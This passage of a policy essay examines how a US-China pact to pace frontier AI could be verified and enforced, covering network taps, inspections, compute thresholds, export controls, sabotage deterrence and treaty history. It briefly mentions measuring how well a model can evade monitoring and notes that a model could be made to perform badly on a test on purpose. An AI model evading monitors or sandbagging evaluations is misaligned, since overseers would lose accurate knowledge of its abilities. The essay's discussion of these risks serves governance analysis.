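Chips could help rivals check an agreement by producing signed records of their work. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced security features that could make this possible with further development. Britain's AI Security Institute has already used some of these features in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

A pilot between cooperating parties is a much easier test than a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues found that researchers with small budgets had repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's hardware security features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

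A separate device avoids some of these problems because states can add it to existing data centres and design it for security alone. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose "digital perimeters" that record the traffic of a whole group of chips. They make deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, according to IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance*, a summary from a think tank whose staff contributed. In April 2026 Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published a detailed design based on the same idea. It would work like this:

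1. All data entering or leaving the data centre passes through the device.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each message's address information where someone could hide a signal. It uses random numbers that both countries help to generate, so neither controls them.
3. It calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the contents. Inspectors receive only the hashes. The company can read everything sent to them, so it can confirm that no secrets are leaking.
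4. The company keeps the original data. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes, and the company sends the matching data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the work and check that it obeyed the rules.

If the company changed its records afterwards, they would no longer match the fingerprints. But it could still have made a false declaration from the start, so the fourth step is to repeat the calculations. Repeating them exactly is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results on different runs.

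The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre through the cables. It would not stop the work itself, and guards would also have to watch for people carrying the results out. It would do nothing about an undeclared data centre.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They say that some of its parts are already on sale and that stock exchanges use similar equipment at very high speeds. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another design, which would check random samples of the records to keep costs down.

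Sensors that measure how much electricity the chips use are a cruder alternative. Inspectors compare the readings with what the declared work should need. A large unexplained excess is suspicious, but a small secret project could fit within the margin of error.

Rodriguez and Cox report an initial hardware cost of less than $10 billion for the whole system, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. That is small next to what companies spend on chips. Time is a bigger obstacle, since *Plan A* allows one or two years to develop the technology. Baker and colleagues think determined states could probably get around such devices until engineers have made substantial progress and experts have tried hard to break them.

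### People inside and spies outside

Anthropic has given embedded evaluators a first serious trial. METR, the evaluation group, was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted much of the key evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

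This is a reasonable compromise for the American public, who can at least learn that a trusted outsider saw more than they did. It would be much less useful to a rival, because officials in Beijing would have to take an American organisation's word about evidence that an American company had removed.

Choussat and Khoja propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, question staff and walk through the data centres. Because companies already keep most of these records, Choussat and Khoja think inspections could start without new technology. Inspectors could also check compliance with rules that satellites cannot monitor, such as a ban on AI systems doing research on their own.

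Mutual inspection would expose each side's trade secrets to the other. Choussat and Khoja answer that spies can steal most of them anyway, since staff move between companies and secrets circulate on office chat. They also cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's military bases. But counting warheads does not teach an inspector how to build one, whereas a developer's code and training records come close to showing how to build its AI. Inspection could therefore help the weaker side catch up, which is what American supporters of pacing most want to avoid.

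Whistleblowers can reveal a breach without giving a rival all of a project's other information. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise a lie. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to silence them, and could receive a reward for a true report. Inspectors can also conduct interviews, hoping that people who are lying will contradict each other.

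Both methods rely on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. The published list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, and the list for Google's Gemini has 1,254. A secret project would try to use fewer people, all carefully chosen, and AI agents make that easier as they take over more of the research. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project could also face far worse than losing a job, so a reporting programme that works in California might get no reports in Shenzhen.

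Intelligence services can search without consent, and they can help detect both breaches of an agreement and attempts to evade other methods of checking. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government that reveals how it knows something may lose the source, so it may ask others to believe an accusation without showing them the evidence. Smaller countries would have to rely on the United States and China to monitor each other.

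### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses training compute thresholds as a proxy for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. The proxy gets worse every year as algorithms improve.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, work that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years (10^26 ÷ 6²). The table compares this with the slower, threefold rate behind the MIRI draft treaty and assumes that the H100s run at half their top speed for 90 days.

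| Years from now | Operations needed (threefold gains) | H100s needed | Operations needed (sixfold gains) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 26,000 | 10^26 | 26,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 8,600 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2,900 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 710 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 950 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 120 |

The methods Baker and colleagues describe are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. If the number of chips needed fell sixfold each year, a project that now needs 26,000 would drop below that size within two years. Governments could lower the compute limit each year to keep up, but a limit of 10^26 operations would then reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 in about two and a half years. It would then cover many more organisations, most of them harmless.

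The sixfold rate may not last, and an efficiency gain found on one kind of model may not carry over to another. Still, Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed limit to hold forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest abilities while people prepare defences, before those abilities become cheap enough for anyone to copy. States could gain more time by restricting chip production or large experiments on algorithms, at considerable cost.

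California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but by December 2026 that threshold already missed many of the most capable models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, with less than that (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

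The post called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that Kaplan had written "most", so the strongest models may have used more, and that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. That is a fair correction, but regulators would have to set the limit low enough to catch a dangerous ability before knowing how much compute it takes.

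OpenAI's proposed limits rest partly on perplexity, which researchers also express as pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures but objected that loss does not measure the effects of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. If an agreement limited only the first stage, developers could put more effort into the second, a shift that Kaplan warns may bring its own safety risks.

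Anthropic would instead combine three measures: what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. Independent evaluators inside the company would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

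These measures track the danger more closely than a count of operations, but they are much harder for a rival to check. Satellite images can help estimate how many chips a company has, but not how much of its research is done by AI. A developer could also deliberately make a model perform badly on a test. The more an agreement relies on such measures, the more it depends on people with access to the company.

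Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting what companies do with their compute so that it stays useful. In one example, a company reduces the share of its compute it uses to make AI more capable from about two thirds to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. The company would log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then check the totals.

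Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, partly because a company could pass off work on capabilities as something else. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. For a company with as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025, 6% would be about 71,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in roughly a month. Auditors could therefore confirm that a company had slowed down a great deal overall, but could not rule out a single large training run.

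### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments have tried relying on a promise that nobody checks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian pharmaceutical research centres. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some Western scientists found the official story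 plausible, and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

Intelligence and an accident that killed dozens of people had raised suspicion about the Soviet biological weapons programme, but had not produced proof that could make Moscow stop. Insiders eventually confirmed that the programme existed. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

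Without inspections, honest behaviour also earned no trust. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to America, recalled believing that it still ran one in secret. In the 1990s, members of the convention negotiated a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Sceptics of AI inspections make the same two objections.

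A large AI project is easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory because it needs thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. But each gain in efficiency makes dangerous AI projects easier to hide, and so more like biological weapons projects, which can be hidden in a small building with a legitimate use. The Biological Weapons Convention is therefore a better guide to what happens after compute limits weaken than to the next year or two.

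### Whether partial detection is enough

Sceptics of an agreement with China argue that no government would accept monitoring that exposed its companies' secrets, and that devices designed to protect those secrets are not yet secure against a state that wants to cheat. Making them secure could take years, and until then neither country could rely on the other to slow down. Choussat and Khoja, who set out this argument in order to reject it, reply that human inspectors could do the job now. That would be politically difficult, because each government would have to open its best companies to its main rival.

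Wagman argues that checks only need to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. Her argument works best when a breach takes a long time. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project in any month. They would have a 47% chance of finding it within six months, or 72% with a second, independent method that was equally good. If better algorithms let the cheater finish in three months, the chance with one method would fall to 27%. Efficiency gains also make a secret project smaller, which makes it harder still to detect.

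False alarms also limit what partial detection can achieve. Suppose inspectors check 100 sites a year, one of which is cheating. They have an 80% chance of catching the cheat but wrongly accuse 5% of the honest sites. They would raise about five false alarms a year, and only one alarm in about seven would be real. A government that restarted its own projects at the first alarm would soon wreck the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages, from a request for an explanation to a closer inspection and perhaps a temporary pause at the site.

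The risk of being caught deters a government only if it would lose something as a result. It likely would under agreements on incidents and testing, where one breach rarely decides the competition. A state that expected a secret project to give it permanent superiority might accept even a 72% chance of discovery, especially if discovery came too late for anyone to respond. In that case, inspectors would have to find the project early enough to stop it.

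A Lawfare essay based on a report about AI verification concludes that checking behaviour in AI is possible but not trivial. That seems right for large projects in declared data centres, if governments let inspectors in. As of 2026, sceptics have the better case on whether anyone could verify a permanent worldwide limit on training while protecting every company's secrets.

The devices need a year or more of development, so governments would have to start work before agreeing on any limit. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Engineers from both countries could begin by trying to break the same device in a data centre that held no secrets.

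## Why states and companies would join, comply or leave

A government will keep an agreement only if it expects to do better that way than by cheating or leaving. Inspectors can discover a breach, but no court can force the United States or China to comply, so the rewards and penalties have to come from the agreement and its other members.

How long a government expects the rewards of a pact to last matters as much as their size. Suppose a pact is worth 3 points a year to each member, and a secret breach would gain a member 10 points but end the pact. A government that expects the pact to last ten years would lose 30 points to gain 10, so it complies. One that expects superintelligence to settle the competition within two years would lose only 6, so it cheats. Governments are therefore most likely to keep an AI pact while their leaders think superintelligence is far away, though leaders also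 see the least need for a pact then.

### Reasons to join

Governments that fear the same accident can find it worthwhile to hold back without being paid to. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of Trump and Xi's agenda before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But a government that worries only about its rival's accidents wants the rival to stop, and has reason to stop too only if it also distrusts its own project. Trump's dismissal of existential danger suggests that he doesn't distrust his own country's project.

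A frightening event could quickly make states more willing to join. American, British and Soviet negotiators had argued for years about banning nuclear tests before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Ten months after the crisis, the three countries signed a treaty that ended their tests in the atmosphere.

Countries that are behind need a different reason to join, because a limit on development could keep them behind. Leading countries could offer them computing power, access to models or a share of the profits. Such an offer is more convincing if delivery starts when a country joins, because a promise to share a future superintelligence would be hard to enforce against whoever controlled it.

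A company gains from a pact that also binds its rivals and protects it from competition lawsuits. Once governments write the pact into law, the company can escape it only by moving or hiding its work. A fine may not deter a developer with billions of dollars in revenue, but losing its supply of chips could stop its next training run. A country that imports its chips is vulnerable in the same way, which is why many enforcement proposals rely on chips.

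### What treaties have achieved

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties work, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. One of the researchers told Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*) that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. About 82 of these had enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

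Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The researchers found no significant intended effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Some treaties may have done harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. It suggests that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them.

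Enforcement, such as financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies, was the only design feature that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This suggests that inspections and published reports may not be enough for AI, since they expose a breach without penalizing it.

The evidence is limited, partly because a treaty can work without having been studied well enough to show it. Governments also tend to accept penalties for promises they already mean to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it did not test anything like a pact between the United States and China. Larger negotiating forums tended to produce weaker results, which favours starting with a small group, but the researchers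 call that pattern only suggestive.

They also found larger effects at signing than after ratification. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing a treaty may itself change how governments behave. If so, talks on AI could be useful before anyone has worked out how to enforce a limit. But the difference may also arise because a treaty's effects fade over time.

Voluntary agreements can leave their members' policies largely unchanged. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers that poorer countries need. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* studied four high-income countries four years later, and most of the people interviewed reported no significant change in policy as a direct result of the code. The paper explains this using three conditions that Hoffman and a co-author had proposed for such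 agreements: members' own interests must favour compliance, institutions must promote it or penalise breaches, and groups with enough resources must campaign for it. The White House Accord on AI has no penalties, and its signatories' commercial interests often favour speed.

### Chip controls as a lever

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has not tightened the restrictions every year. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. One condition was that the total computing performance of the exported chips could not exceed half that of the chips shipped to American customers for domestic use, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export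 License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned from there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the department's unit, which converts to about 760 Nvidia H100s. Running at half speed, that many chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 in about four months, so the rule covers projects far below the frontier. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres already above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk further restrictions.

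A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November. The model was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The new rule could delay it into 2027.

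These are forecasts from unnamed sources, and Moonshot's depends on a complete cut-off. Z.ai has partly worked around the shortage with a smaller model, released in November, that it says matches models about three or four times its size. If the shortage leads Chinese developers to get more from each chip, export controls will slow them now but make a later limit on compute harder to enforce.

Congress may tighten the controls further. By 3 December, its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill and had obtained the last approval they needed from a committee chairman (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 4 December 2026). Neither house had yet held its final vote.

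| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect on a pact with China |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block other licences | The president could offer Beijing less |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Inspectors would have better records |
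| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to align their rules | China would find it harder to replace American chips |

A control is useful in bargaining only if the other side can get it lifted by changing its behaviour. The November rule does not allow this, because it depends on where a company or its parent is based. Even if DeepSeek admitted foreign inspectors, companies abroad would still need a licence to rent it computing power. The United States could instead license chips for monitored data centres in China and stop the supply after a breach. China would gain computing power for its hospitals and factories, and the United States would learn how China was using it.

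Such an exchange would face two difficulties. First, Beijing may value access to American chips less than Moonshot does. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, AsiaOne reported. Second, a president who offered chips in return for restraint could expect more political pressure at home. Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi during the September visit, amid the dispute covered in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

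Supporters of the controls say that a larger American lead makes everyone safer. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Amodei wants a lead so that American developers have time to take precautions, but neither the November rule nor the accord requires them to use it that way. The argument would be much stronger if each tightening of the controls came with longer compulsory safety testing in America.

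Opponents reply that China will not accept limits on AI from a country that is trying to keep it weak. When Congress moved to add the three bills to the defence bill in July, Beijing called the American curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). After the Shenzhen summit, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the latest curbs to test the two countries' fragile détente.

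Export controls have not prevented all agreement between the United States and China so far, since the two governments agreed on an incident channel while the controls were in force. An agreement to limit the pace of AI development would require more trust than a channel for warnings. China would be accepting a limit while behind, and would need to believe that the United States would lift the controls in return. In late 2026, the United States was using the controls as a substitute for an agreement rather than as a way to get one.

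### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would enforce restraint by threatening to wreck a rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has five steps:

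1. A state begins a project that could give it lasting dominance over others.
2. Its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI, so they would rather disable the project than wait.
3. They start by spying, then secretly tamper with the training. If that fails, they attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, and in the last resort they bomb it.
4. The state cannot reliably protect the project. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it.
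5. Each state expects all this, so none tries for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the default situation. To keep it stable, they propose that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. While it lasts, it would give states a reason to accept verification, because rivals are less likely to attack a project by mistake if they can inspect it. They also think states will break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

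This kind of deterrence works only if a rival detects the project in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for other states to watch and sabotage the work. Developers have good reasons to improve their security, but each improvement makes it harder for other states to do either. An attack can also make the next project harder to find. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq continued its nuclear weapons work in secret.

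Secret sabotage is also hard to tell from an ordinary fault, because training is unpredictable. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage, since an attacker can pass off the damage as an accident. But a developer that blames a bug has not learned to fear its rival, and one whose training fails by itself may suspect an attack that never happened. The best-known precedent for secret sabotage is Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed thousands more.

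States would also need to know what provokes an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests training a model with advanced hacking abilities as one possible red line. But a developer might discover those abilities only by testing the finished model, and by then the developer could already have copied the weights to another site. Recursive self-improvement is no easier to define, because AI agents are completing a growing share of research tasks and no percentage would obviously justify an attack.

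The worst danger is escalation. If developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* calls "a dangerously unstable situation". An American president might doubt that China would risk war by bombing a data centre in Tennessee, and so ignore the threat. If China then carried it out, the result could be the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Fear of sabotage may make governments more willing to accept inspectors, but relying on it in place of an agreement would be reckless.

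### Countries outside the two powers

Neither Washington nor Beijing controls everything a pact would need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. Malaysia and the Gulf states host large data centres. The government of any of these places could help enforce a limit by cutting off supplies to anyone who breaks it, or weaken the limit by letting those supplies continue.

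Cooperating with export controls puts suppliers' revenue at risk. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. Faisal reports that American negotiators have already softened the MATCH Act, which would now require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the work.

Developing countries can offer sites, cheap electricity and customers, and can help customs officers elsewhere trace smuggled chips. They could instead host a developer that wanted to avoid the rules, and they would have little reason to refuse the investment unless the pact offered them something better.

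The November rule shows why such countries might resent a pact between the two leading powers. It added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers would pass them on to China. Qualifying customers headquartered in the United States are exempt, as Morrison Foerster explains, so a Malaysian company may need a licence when an American company in Malaysia does not. The Business Times reported that by late November, data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting one of Nvidia's newer chips had fallen 7% since the end of October.

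An AI pact that let American and Chinese companies keep their lead while forbidding others to catch up would invite the objection India made to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India refused to join because the treaty exempted five nuclear powers, and it tested its own weapons in 1974 and 1998.

The United States and China could first agree on a limit between themselves, but consult the countries that supply and host chips before signing. They could then offer later members computing power and a vote on any change to the limit. Suppliers would be in the best position to insist on these terms, because the pact would depend on them from the start.

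### The Baruch Plan and the Montreal Protocol

Two agreements that governments tried to reach in the twentieth century suggest which incentives matter most. The first was the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of June 1946 for an international nuclear authority. An earlier draft had said little about punishment, but Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the UN, insisted on a rule that countries could not veto penalties.

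The Soviet Union regarded its veto as its main protection at the UN, where countries friendly to the United States outnumbered it. It also objected to the order of steps, since it would have to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Five days after Baruch spoke, Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries first ban the weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately. That would have required the United States to disarm before it could check other countries.

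Neither side made it easier for the other to accept limits first. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, and the Soviet Union started its first reactor on 25 December. Days later, a UN commission approved the American plan for international control of atomic energy by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have given up his bomb project on any terms, so a better order of steps might not have saved the plan.

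The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. It first required a cut of one half, and members tightened it as substitutes improved. They banned trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave importers a reason to join and producers a reason not to move to those countries. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members agreed to set up a fund to pay for the change, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Every country now belongs. The protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, which treats it as a notable exception among environmental treaties.

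Companies supported limits on CFCs because they had alternatives to sell. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, backed international limits in 1986 while it was developing substitutes. Breaches can also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned chemical. Later research traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

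| Condition | Baruch Plan | Montreal Protocol | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the danger | Yes, after Hiroshima | Strong and growing | Partial |
| Military value of what members give up | Enormous | Very little | Potentially enormous |
| Substitute | None for the bomb | Other chemicals | Existing models and specialised AI |
| Trade pressure | Little on the Soviet Union | A ban on trade with outsiders | Strong, through chips |
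| Help for poorer members | Peaceful nuclear energy, promised for later | A dedicated fund | No fund tied to restraint |
| Who moves first | Disputed | Richer countries | Unsettled |

AI has a concentrated supply chain, as ozone-depleting chemicals did under the Montreal Protocol, and governments could copy the protocol's fund and its later deadlines for poorer countries. But AI lacks adequate substitutes, which did most to make the protocol cheap to obey. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but an existing model will not do everything that a more capable one could, and a government that expects a decisive military advantage from the more capable model will not settle for the existing one. On limits to frontier training, the United States and China are therefore closer to the position of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946, when they failed to agree on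 international control of atomic energy.

They do have one advantage over the negotiators of 1946, because neither has a superintelligence to give up. Both could therefore stop below the same capability limit on the same day. They could also move in small matched steps, for example by each opening one data centre before opening ten. This would become much harder once one of them had passed the limit.

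### Terms of exit

A government is more willing to join an agreement it can leave, because it may fear that a rival will cheat or that a country outside the pact will overtake everyone in it. But if leaving is too easy, a member could use the pact to slow its rivals and then leave when it is ready to win.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which is about as long as it can take to train a frontier model. An AI pact would need a longer notice period, with inspectors and monitoring devices staying in place until it ended. If training took three months and the notice period was nine, the remaining members would have time to negotiate, prepare defences or resume their own work before the departing country could legally begin training. They could also stop its chip deliveries on the day it gave notice.

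Members should be able to respond to a suspected breach without ending the whole agreement. If China found that an American company had trained a model slightly above the agreed limit, it could claim the right to one training run of the same size while keeping its other commitments. Companies need similar terms. OpenAI now decides for itself whether a rival's release justifies adjusting its safeguards. Under a pact, an independent evaluator could make that decision, and any exemption could end when the rival complied.
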